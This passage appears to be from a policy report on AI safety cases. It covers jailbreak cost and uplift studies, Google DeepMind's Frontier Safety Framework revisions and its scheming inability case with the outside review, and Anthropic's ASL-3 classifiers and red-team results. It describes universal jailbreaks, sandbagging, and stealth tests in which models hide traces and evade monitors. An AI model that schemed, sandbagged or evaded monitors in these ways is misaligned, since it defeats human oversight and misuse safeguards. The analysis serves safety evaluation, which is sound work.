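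Next, the developer picks tasks that stand in for the real activity, such as finding a hidden string inside a target system. Finally, it runs those tasks, for instance with people using the model through a chat window and with the model working as an agent. To pass, the model must not raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

If the model gives attackers no useful ability, the argument is complete, and the developer doesn't need to know how many attackers there are or how patient they will be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also distinguishes inability cases from cases based on mitigations.

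Both kinds of argument are vulnerable to weak testing. An evaluator who makes too little effort to draw out a model's abilities will underestimate its danger, and a lazy red team will overestimate the safeguards. Commercial pressure can make this worse. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may choose tasks the model does badly on, and also consider *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

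The apprentice standard has become hard to meet since 2024. UK AISI found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks by late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. One model it tested in 2025 could complete expert-level tasks. AISI's tasks differ from the template's, but a developer with such a model would struggle to argue that it can't help a non-expert, and would need an argument about safeguards instead.

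The two papers also disagree about using numbers. Goemans and colleagues reject a numerical limit as falsely precise. Clymer and colleagues call their own formula a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. The invented calculation gives some support to both positions. Its result is too fragile to treat as a measurement of risk, but working it out shows which estimates the decision depends on, so a reviewer can challenge those first.

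### How well safeguards have held

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026), a survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), maps five practices that developers use against extreme misuse: filtering the training data, post-training techniques, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before deployment. In the uplift model, refusal training, monitoring and access control raise E(r) because they make it slower to get harmful answers. Filtering can lower p₁ by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, and a jailbreak can't recover what the model never learned. Clymer and colleagues regard the effectiveness of filtering as an open question, partly because dangerous knowledge often has legitimate uses. Evaluations provide the numbers for the calculation and inform the design of the other safeguards.

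Safeguards have improved. UK AISI found that the later of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak, though it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who co-wrote the example case, reports that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months. He also finds little relation between how capable a model is and how well it resists jailbreaks, and attributes the gains to engineering work. Companies therefore can't count on safeguards improving as models become more capable.

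Seven hours is a large improvement on 10 minutes, but a short delay in a project that takes at least two weeks. If a jailbreak found in that time works on every later request, a developer who used the experts' figure directly would calculate almost no reduction in risk from refusals and classifiers. The case would then depend on bans and rapid patching, or on evidence that novices take far longer than experts, which is probably true until an expert publishes the method.

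Results from July 2026 are more encouraging for some companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI (2026) tested four models under the same conditions with several hundred thousand automated prompts. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated how much an attacker using its toolkit would have to spend to find one. An attack that worked across every domain cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

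That lower bound is less than half of the novice's $30,000 budget, so even the two best results wouldn't show that the safeguards would stop him. The dollar figures are also hard to translate into E(r). They assume a low-effort attacker, and on some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. But the attacker in the estimate already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which a novice would have to build or find. FAR.AI describes the results as a floor and doesn't certify any model as secure.

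A test is also evidence only for the version of the safeguards that the testers saw. In the example safety case, the developer has to show that the safeguards under test are no stronger than those deployed to customers. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had flagged for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. More broadly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that evidence on how safeguards perform across real-world uses is limited and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose.

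Differences between companies create another problem for the uplift model. Its baseline is the risk that would exist if the developer did not release its assistant, so it includes the help attackers can get from competitors. Suppose, in the invented example, that a competitor's poorly protected assistant has already raised the success rate from 0.1% to 0.9%. The company's assistant would then add only 0.1 successes a year, which meets the limit without any safeguards. Every company could make the same argument about its competitors, and each could pass while successful attacks rose from 0.1 to one a year.

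## Google DeepMind's requirement of an approved safety case

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, requires a safety case before it releases a model that has passed one of its capability thresholds (Critical Capability Levels). This requirement appears in its Frontier Safety Framework, which has gone through four versions since May 2024. Google DeepMind calls safeguards "mitigations" and separates those on a deployed model, such as refusal training and monitoring, from security for the model weights.

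### From an option to a rule

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, set thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. It also described four levels of deployment safeguards, ranging from ordinary refusal training and filtering (Level 0) to preventing all access to a capability (Level 3), which the company called an open research problem.

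A safety case appeared only at Level 2, where the company would use it to set a target for the safeguards' robustness, aiming to keep incidents below a number fixed in advance. The company would deploy the model only after showing, with a red team's help, that the safeguards met the target.

Google DeepMind had not yet decided which thresholds called for which level, and left that for future versions. A model could therefore reach the biosecurity threshold without anyone having to write a safety case, and version 1.0 did not say who would approve one. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticized the framework because no test result or other trigger led to any particular safeguard, and because the document often used "aim" but never "commit".

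Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) extended the Level 2 procedure to every misuse threshold. Staff develop the safeguards and a safety case together. A corporate governance body then reviews the case for each threshold the model has reached, and the model goes to general release only if that body finds the case adequate. Staff update the case afterwards as red-teaming continues and their understanding of the threats changes. Google DeepMind explained in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that all critical capabilities warrant this more thorough process.

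The rule covered only "general availability", meaning public release for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses. Internal use and previews for selected customers needed no approved case. Google DeepMind also warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

The revision that made the safety case mandatory also removed its most testable part, the target for incidents. A red team could have shown that the safeguards missed the number stated under version 1.0, but version 2.0 required the governance body to decide whether the company had minimised severe risk to "an appropriate level".

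### Wider coverage and lower thresholds

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) extended the requirement to all external deployments and dropped the warning about other companies. It also moved machine learning research out of the misuse category. A model that speeds up AI development can be dangerous even if it is never released externally, for example if it becomes better at undermining human control. Google DeepMind therefore required an approved safety case before deploying such a model internally at large scale, as well as before releasing it externally.

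Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a lower tier of thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels, which mark the point where a model may pose a risk of significant but not severe harm. Of the two so far, one concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other concerns *stealth* (the ability to get round basic oversight) and *situational awareness* (the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs).

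A model at a tracked threshold needs only a residual risk assessment. A model at a critical threshold also needs a safety case.

| Version | What triggers a safety case | Internal use that needs one | What counts as acceptable | Who approves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, May 2024 | No fixed trigger | None specified | Incidents below a number set in advance | Nobody named |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Misuse threshold, before general release | None | Severe risk minimised to an "appropriate level" | "Appropriate corporate governance body" |
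| 3.0, September 2025 | Misuse or machine learning threshold, before external deployment | Large-scale use past a machine learning threshold | Added likelihood of severe harm reduced to an "acceptable level" | "Appropriate governance function" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Critical threshold for misuse or machine learning, before external deployment | High-risk use past a machine learning threshold | Added likelihood of harm reduced to an "acceptable level" | "Appropriate governance function" |

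The change from "large scale" to "high-risk" internal use affects which deployments need a safety case. Suppose a model has passed a machine learning threshold, and ten engineers want to use it to build Google's internal security systems. Version 3.0 probably wouldn't have required a case, because ten users are not a large-scale deployment. Version 3.1 does, because it gives internal security infrastructure as an example of high-risk use. If 10,000 employees want to use the same model to draft emails, version 3.0 would have required a case, but version 3.1 probably doesn't. The newer rule matches the requirement to the risk more closely, but someone inside the company has to classify each use correctly.

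For misuse thresholds, the requirement still does not cover internal use. Google DeepMind currently judges that background checks and access restrictions deal with the risk of misuse by its own staff.

Version 3.1 also changed the approver's question from whether the safety case is adequate to whether the residual risk is acceptable. The assessment of the safeguards took the form of a safety case under version 3.0, but under version 3.1 the case supplements a residual risk assessment. This gives the approver more room to accept a model whose safety case has a gap, if other considerations make the risk look acceptable.

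The requirement for an internal safety case may take effect late. In version 1.0, a model reached the lower machine learning threshold if it could significantly accelerate AI research. In version 2.0, it reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to do so. Since version 3.0, the threshold has been reached if the model "has been used" to do so and AI progress has substantially accelerated as a result. Read literally, this wording requires Google DeepMind to make a safety case for internal work only after that work has accelerated AI progress.

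*Alert thresholds* partly make up for this. The company sets them slightly below the critical thresholds, and a model that crosses one gets a response plan, which doesn't have to include a safety case. Google DeepMind also promises a full capability assessment before a model's first external deployment, but it sets no equivalent deadline for the model's first internal use.

### What Google DeepMind accepts

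None of the later versions gives a number for acceptable risk. Version 3.1 instead lists considerations for misuse: how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will deploy the model, how capable and well protected other public models are, and how often related incidents have happened. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often be partly subjective and that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

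The comparison with other public models allows the same argument that the invented company used to meet its limit. If another company's model has reached the same threshold and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may count its own release as adding little risk. Yet it defines the misuse thresholds by comparison with a world without generative AI. A model that is dangerous enough to need a safety case by that standard can therefore still be judged acceptable because a competitor's safeguards are weaker.

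Under version 3.1, evidence that few people try to misuse models at a given threshold can justify weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for common harms such as fraud, but a lack of past incidents is weak evidence that a more capable model won't be used in a mass-casualty attack. That evidence comes mostly from years when models could offer an attacker little help.

Google DeepMind handles security separately from deployment safeguards. It recommends a security level for each critical threshold, based on a scale from RAND, and tests its infrastructure by methods such as simulated break-ins. But it may accept a lower level if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because the protection matches that of similar models elsewhere. The safety case is part of the procedure for deployment safeguards, so a case could pass review without any claim about theft of the model's weights.

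### Who can say no

The approver in versions 3.0 and 3.1 is "the appropriate governance function". Neither version identifies it, describes its membership or explains how independent it is from the people who want to release the model. Version 3.1 added a short governance section that refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. It mentions no outside approver, and the company does not promise to publish its safety cases. If a model past a critical threshold poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities.

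The framework has become less explicit about what happens if safeguards fall short. Under version 1.0, if safeguards weren't ready in time, the company would pause deployment or development, or take further steps such as more precise testing. In version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no such passage. They still bar external deployment without approval, but further development requires only adequate security, so the company can keep increasing a model's capabilities after it fails review, while staff work on its safeguards.

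### A published case about scheming

In May 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which contains a safety case about *scheming*, the covert pursuit of aims that conflict with the developer's intentions. The case is an inability argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined it in detail in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

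The framework didn't require this case. Version 2.0, then in force, required a safety case only for misuse thresholds. For deceptive models, it only set out what developers should do in future. According to the reviewers, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which describes the model and its test results, cites the case and reports that an experimental version from March 2025 did not reach an alert threshold. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research.

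Even so, versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the framework both cite the paper where they define a safety case. The paper is an odd template for most of the cases the framework requires, because a developer can no longer argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability once the model has passed a misuse threshold. A machine learning case could still include an argument that the model is unable to scheme, since a model may be good enough to speed up research and still be unable to deceive the people supervising it.

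In outline, the argument runs as follows.

- **Top claim:** the model, as deployed, could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.
  - **Claim 1:** to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness.
    - **Stealth:** ordinary oversight prevents humans from causing severe harm, except perhaps the most skilled, and oversight of AI will be at least as strong. The stated evidence is threat modelling and examples.
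    - **Situational awareness:** the stated evidence is expert consensus.
  - **Claim 2:** the model lacks at least one of these two abilities.
    - **Stealth:** the test tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires, and the model does worse on them than humans.
    - **Situational awareness:** a model that fails the test tasks lacks basic situational awareness, and this model fails them.

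If both claims are true, the top claim follows. Harm requires two abilities, so the absence of either one prevents it.

This structure makes Claim 1 very valuable. Suppose the tests justify 90% confidence that the model lacks sufficient stealth and 90% confidence that it lacks situational awareness (invented figures), and that the two judgements are independent. The chance that it lacks at least one is then 99%. But if either ability alone were enough to cause severe harm, the developer would have to show that the model lacks both, and the same results would support only 81% confidence. The reviewers argue for this stricter form because a stealthy model with no situational awareness might find the facts it needs in its instructions, and a model that understands its situation but hides badly might persuade employees to relax their supervision.

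### What the tests covered

The case relies on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In the stealth tests, the model tries, for example, to hide the traces of a forbidden action, get prohibited content past an automated monitor, break rules profitably over a long task, or steer a person towards a bad decision without being noticed. The human comparison groups were small, and the paper advises readers to treat their scores with caution.

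Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the tests of covering its tracks and evading the monitor. Barrett and colleagues consider these the most informative results, because a model with strong, general stealth should have done much better. The long task is harder to interpret, because a model could fail it through bad planning alone. Current models swayed people without detection between 35% and 56% of the time on the test of steering decisions. The reviewers regard this as a test of persuasion more than of stealth, but the result hardly supports a claim that human oversight is reliable.

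In nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model has to notice that it can't finish a task unless it changes a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. Current models generally failed the eleven tests, which shows that they don't reliably discover and remove this kind of obstacle. A model could also fail because it gives up easily or uses tools badly, even if it understands its situation fairly well.

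### The defeaters its writers declared

Phuong and colleagues listed several defeaters of their own. A model might have some other superhuman skill, such as writing code that no reviewer can follow, and so need less stealth than a human would. It might act too fast for its supervisors or have many more chances to do damage. Companies might supervise AI less closely than they supervise employees, because they have too much AI-written code to review or because close supervision costs money.

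Other declared defeaters concern the evidence. The tests may be too specific, or so difficult that the model could fail them and still manage an easier act of sabotage in real use. The testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, better scaffolding may raise that ability later, or the model may have been sandbagging.

The reviewers list 20 defeaters and credit Google DeepMind with having already noted ten of them. This openness is one of the case's strengths. But Phuong and colleagues still judged that the case would hold in the near future, without estimating how likely the defeaters were or explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable. The reviewers conclude that the case is incomplete, because anyone who accepts a risk needs to know how large it is.

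Sandbagging would undermine both halves of Claim 2 at once, since the model could deliberately fail both the stealth tests and the awareness tests. The two judgements would then not be independent, and the 99% in the invented example would be too high. The argument would also become partly circular, because the testers trust the model's failures by assuming that it can't fail on purpose.

### How the outside review worked

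Six people reviewed the case, each for about a day a week over three months. The team included specialists in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, but some had never worked on a safety case. They followed the Assurance 2.0 method, which was developed with help from Robin Bloomfield, who also co-wrote the paper. Google DeepMind clarified what the top claim meant before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little involvement.

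Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group wouldn't settle on one view too early. Many of the problems they later documented were already visible at this stage. The team then checked the scope of the claims and the logic of each step. Two members took one branch each and criticised each other's work. The team also mapped ways an internally deployed model could cause severe harm, and wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments that the original case doesn't justify its conclusion.

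The reviewers weighed each test result by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They decided against publishing numerical ratios because the inputs were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much. They concluded that the tests moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth on these particular tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the stealth that matters in real deployment. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness.

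### What the reviewers found missing

The case doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to use their own standard of a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. It also doesn't specify whether "internal deployment" means use by researchers at Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain software that billions of people use. Test results might be good enough for the first setting but far too weak for the second.

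Another gap is that Google DeepMind mainly tested the underlying model in isolation. In real use, the model works inside a larger system, which the reviewers divide into 11 components, including memory, tools, access controls, monitors and human reviewers. Memory could let the model collect facts about its situation over many sessions, and scaffolding could combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful action. A deployed system may therefore reach dangerous levels of stealth or awareness even if the model alone doesn't.

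The reviewers criticize Claim 1 most directly. Its evidence on oversight is a short paragraph asserting that companies have historically prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging them. The reviewers cite two accidents as counterevidence. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, an erroneous software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

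Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so only the CrowdStrike example meets their definition. Both failures were also mistakes, whereas the safety case is about deliberate deception. The CrowdStrike failure is still a problem for the premise, because a damaging change got past ordinary controls without anyone trying to hide it. A misaligned model with the right access might only need to make a change that looks like an honest mistake, which would take much less stealth than the safety case assumes.

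Some of the reviewers' other routes to harm involve no scheming. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent too much access and a careless code reviewer approves a change that brings down customers' systems. These routes count against the top claim as written, which covers any severe harm from the model. They are much weaker objections to the narrower claim, made in most of the paper's text, that the model can't cause severe harm *through scheming*. Google DeepMind could answer many of these objections by adding "through scheming" to the top claim, but it would then need separate arguments for accidents and misuse.

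The objection to relying on behavioural tests is harder to answer. The reviewers say that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can establish this by testing a black box. The case has 16 tests, but to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below that level, a developer would need about three billion independent trials, all representative of real use, without a failure.

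No frontier model could meet that standard on behavioural evidence, though, and the reviewers themselves describe the gaps as typical of the field. They judged the paper as if it justified a high-criticality deployment, which may be more than it was meant to justify. They also found it more explicit about its structure and its reliance on tests than most public justifications for deploying frontier models. Google DeepMind also released the tests for others to use.

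### When the argument stops working

According to the reviewers, the case claims to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors for about four months. That limit isn't tied to any measurable sign that the argument has failed. The argument also has to hold while the company improves some of the relevant abilities, since an assistant that understands its surroundings and plans creatively is more useful to customers. The reviewers want the writers of a case to state in advance which observations would invalidate it.

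Version 3.1's threshold for stealth and situational awareness indicates roughly when the inability argument no longer works. A model reaches it when the two abilities are strong enough that, without safeguards, Google DeepMind can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". But this is a tracked threshold, so reaching it triggers periodic residual risk assessments but not a safety case. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 used nearly the same definition for a critical threshold, although version 3.0 described it as illustrative and attached no criteria for acceptable risk.

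Under the current rules, a model that can scheme therefore doesn't need a safety case until it also reaches one of the machine learning thresholds or a critical misuse threshold. An approver still has to accept the residual risk before external deployment or high-risk internal use. Google DeepMind can meet this requirement by showing that its safeguards are good enough, or by judging that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. The second option is a trustworthiness argument, and the evidence for it is hard to trust when the model may be able to deceive its testers.

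### What the reviewers recommend

For this case, Barrett and colleagues recommend a narrower top claim, a broader set of awareness tests that includes memory and repeated sessions, and tests of the whole deployed system. They also want evidence that human reviewers and monitors catch bad behaviour under realistic pressure. An argument that depends on a particular kind of oversight should apply only where that oversight is in place.

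More generally, they ask developers to state which decision a safety case supports, define the system and the harm it covers, and identify its weakest parts. The organisation should be listed as the author, because it takes responsibility for the deployment and reviewers may be uncomfortable criticising the work of named employees. If some evidence can't be published for security or commercial reasons, the developer should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

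They also want reviewers to try to prove that the system is unsafe, and the developer to answer their objections over several rounds. With closer contact with the developer, they could have rejected this case early and asked for the missing descriptions of the system and its risks before studying the tests. Instead they spent part of their four person-months reconstructing that information. Their paper appeared in April 2026, eleven months after the safety case and well after the case's four-month window had closed. To affect a release, a review would have to start while the developer is still building the model, and the reviewers don't say how quickly one could be done.

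## Anthropic's 2025 argument for its biological and chemical misuse safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and published its argument that the model's safeguards against misuse for weapons were adequate. The argument followed rules Anthropic had adopted seven months earlier. Anthropic had to rely on safeguards because it could no longer show that the model lacked the dangerous capability. In its scheming case, published the same month, Google DeepMind instead made an inability argument, which holds that a model lacks the capability to cause the harm.

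### From named safeguards to criteria

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Level (ASL) standards, which become stricter as models become more capable. ASL-2 is the baseline. ASL-3 consists of a deployment standard to guard against misuse and a security standard to guard against theft of the model's weights. Both ASL-3 standards apply once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon and use it.

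The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, named specific measures for ASL-3. Version 2.0, in force from October 2024, replaced them with an overall target and criteria for showing that the company has met it. For deployment, the target is that the safeguards withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic said in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that safety case methods had inspired its new procedures.

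Under these procedures, staff argue in a *Capability Report* that a model is far enough below every threshold. If they can't make that inability argument, Anthropic must act as though the model had passed the threshold, and staff must make the case in a *Safeguards Report* that the safeguards meet the required standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, decide whether each argument succeeds. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, before going ahead. About once a year, outside reviewers check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

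Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from March 2025, added a higher CBRN threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. It also split the threshold for automated AI research into two, and the lower one calls for an affirmative case on misalignment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the seven criteria for ASL-3 deployment, which Anthropic first applied in May 2025.

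| Criterion | What Anthropic must show | What it published in May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat modelling | A compelling case that it has mapped the ways an attacker could cause a catastrophe with the system | A summary, with the details kept internal |
| Defence in depth | A series of barriers, each built to catch attempts that get past the others | A description of the barriers |
| Red-teaming | Tests in which realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly raises their ability to cause harm | Test results and an argument from them |
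| Rapid remediation | Evidence that staff will find and fix jailbreaks before these meaningfully raise the danger | Test results on repair, a description of detection |
| Monitoring | Evidence, specified in advance, that would show risk is in the accepted range, and a schedule for reviews | A list of things to watch, without target figures |
| Trusted users | Rules for giving vetted users a less restricted model, and a demonstration that other controls protect equally well | A description of the vetting |
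| Third-party environments | Records of how the model meets the other criteria on partners' platforms | A short list of measures, with the details kept internal |

### SaferAI's objection

SaferAI objected in 2024 that version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy was less precise than version 1.0. Under version 1.0, a model counted as showing early signs of being able to replicate itself if it succeeded on 50% of a listed set of tasks. Version 2.0 instead had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, with no test score to define it. It also replaced specified safeguards with objectives that Anthropic would later show it had met. SaferAI had expected the policy to become more specific as the science matured. It warned that a company under competitive pressure could relax its criteria, and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it to handle the matter.

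Anthropic made the change to gain flexibility. In the changelog to version 2.0, it argued that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one. It also wanted to adapt its safeguards as its understanding improved. Anthropic cited its first year under the policy, when, for example, it finished one round of evaluations three days late and replaced tasks that the old policy had listed as placeholders.

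The placeholders weaken SaferAI's comparison a little, because the old threshold was less fixed than a figure of 50% suggests. A three-day delay is still a poor reason to stop naming safeguards. Anthropic's better reason is the one behind Karnofsky's version of the commitment, which also sets conditions on results. Such conditions improve on a list of safeguards only if someone can tell when the results fail to meet them. In a footnote to the red-teaming criterion, Anthropic declines to specify the number of hours, the level of access or the pass mark, because the right pass mark depends on how good its monitoring and repairs are. SaferAI's complaint therefore holds for the safeguards, since the new criteria are more demanding than the old list but let Anthropic decide what is sufficient.

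### Activating the standard without a proven need

Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the CBRN threshold for ASL-2. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tests for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) lists the evaluations, which included trials of how much the model helped novices plan to acquire a bioweapon, long virology tasks, and attempts to evade DNA-order screening. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, though the results did not establish that it had. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

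In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic calls the activation precautionary and says it might return to ASL-2 if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need the stricter standard. It had already decided to put stronger protections on its next top model, partly to be ready before they were required and partly to start finding flaws in them.

Doubt about Opus 4's capability counted against releasing it under the old safeguards, so Anthropic didn't have to wait for proof of danger. The burden of proof should work this way under a threshold commitment. The policy also required Anthropic to check that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4, and Anthropic concluded that it didn't.

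### What Anthropic took the standard to require

The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted copy of the internal one. It begins by interpreting Anthropic's own standard, which requires safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse". Anthropic considers the danger real enough to act on but says nobody can yet reliably quantify it. It therefore takes the standard to mean that it must identify the most salient and likely ways that AI could help individuals build and use CBRN weapons, and put significant obstacles in their way.

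Anthropic acknowledges that its standard could be read more strictly, as requiring safeguards that block every route or work every time. It rejects that reading because the policy provides for monitoring and repairs, which would be pointless if the company expected perfect defences, and because the burden would be out of proportion to the benefit. When Anthropic wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and it describes the standard as a commitment to change that.

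"Significant obstacles" is a weaker standard than the criteria set, though it is reasonable not to demand perfection. The red-teaming criterion requires that realistic attackers be *highly unlikely* to get consistent help. A safeguard that delays an attacker by two weeks could be a significant obstacle and still fail that test. Anthropic also published this reading together with its results, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have accepted worse results.

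One part of the standard is stricter than the uplift model in the worked example by Clymer and colleagues. Anthropic counts the harm that AI adds compared with the tools attackers had in 2023, so a competitor's badly protected model doesn't automatically make Anthropic's own look harmless. But the policy allows an exception if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so creates a serious risk. Anthropic may then lower its own requirements, on the grounds that doing so would add little risk, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

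### The threat model

Anthropic expects the most dangerous projects to take weeks or months. A non-expert would need dozens of answers, because the work is difficult, often fails and has several bottlenecks. To get those answers, he would need a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities largely intact. A jailbreak that produces one correct fact, or pages of vague and faulty advice, would help him little.

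The whole argument depends on this threat model, which is also why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks and tolerates some smaller leaks. Anthropic consulted the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and a workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum. The public report only summarises the threat model, and Anthropic says the summary isn't a full defence of it. Keeping the details private to avoid helping attackers is sensible, but readers have to take the argument's most important premise on trust.

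Anthropic gives two reasons to doubt the premise. A novice might get a good plan in a short exchange and carry it out without further help, or might choose a weapon the safeguards weren't designed for. The company thinks both are less likely but says its protection against them is weaker.

The doubt about the choice of weapon matters more than this wording suggests. Anthropic says the new classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, while the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. In assessing whether the safeguards suffice, the company assumes that the attacker's weapon is of a kind the classifiers target. The public argument therefore includes little protection against chemical attacks beyond the ASL-2 measures, such as refusal training.

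### The layers of defence

The main safeguard is a pair of *Constitutional Classifiers*, language models that screen Claude's inputs and outputs and block harmful material as it appears. To build them, Anthropic writes a set of rules (the constitution) that separates prohibited, harmless and borderline uses. A language model then generates example conversations of each kind, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples.

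Slower and more powerful monitors check conversations after the classifiers do. They can't stop an answer but can reveal a jailbreak in use. Anthropic also pays people between $1,500 and $26,000 to report universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. If it learns of a jailbreak, it adjusts the classifiers. This can often take one to ten days, though a more fundamental flaw could take weeks or months to fix. Some customers with a legitimate need, such as biology research, can apply for an exemption from the classifiers. Anthropic vets these customers by hand and keeps monitoring their use.

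Except for the classifiers, Anthropic describes these layers without reporting how well they work. It does not give the share of jailbreaks that the monitors catch, or any test of whether an impostor could pass the vetting.

### What the red teams found

The strongest evidence comes from a public challenge to an earlier version of the classifiers. Contestants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and a grader told them how complete each answer was. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50. In a previous study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unprotected model's.

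Even with a jailbreak for seven of the questions, the fastest of the four needed three more hours of work for the eighth. In terms of the uplift model, the effort kept rising with the number of answers. If a novice needed 36 answers and spent 50 hours on the first eight and three hours on each of the others, the total would be 134 hours, more than three weeks of full-time work. The novice would also have no grader to check which answers were right. Anthropic worries most that a skilled person will publish a complete method, which would let a novice skip much of that work.

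Anthropic also reports that jailbroken answers contained less useful detail than an unprotected model's. They averaged about 4.8 points across the eight questions, against 7.0 for the unprotected model. This comparison is weaker than it looks because contestants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, so their scores mostly reflect where Anthropic set that mark. On one question the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unprotected model's, 4.8 against 4.4, although Anthropic describes the unprotected scores as consistently much higher.

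Anthropic acknowledges the larger gap, which is that the contestants attacked a different system from the one it released. The released classifiers are smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to beat. They also cover biology, while the challenge was about chemistry. Anthropic compared the released classifiers with an older system on a set of successful attacks from its bug bounty. The older system blocked 93.1% of them, and the released classifiers blocked 98.3%. But the older system appears to be the one from the study with 405 testers, not the one from the public challenge, because Anthropic says testers never found a universal jailbreak for it. In another test, the released classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts that combined known jailbreak techniques with 25 harmful biology questions.

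These figures are good evidence that the new system handles known attacks at least as well as the older one. They are weaker evidence about new attacks, which a determined person would look for once the old ones stopped working. Testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks in the candidate systems before release, and Anthropic says it has a fix for each.

### The uplift trial

Anthropic also tested how much a successful jailbreak would help a novice. It recruited 24 people with a science or technical background but no biology experience, divided them into three groups of eight, and gave them up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unprotected model, and the third had the protected model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them.

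The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the internet group. Anthropic concludes that this jailbreak badly damages the model's usefulness, but adds that other jailbreaks may not.

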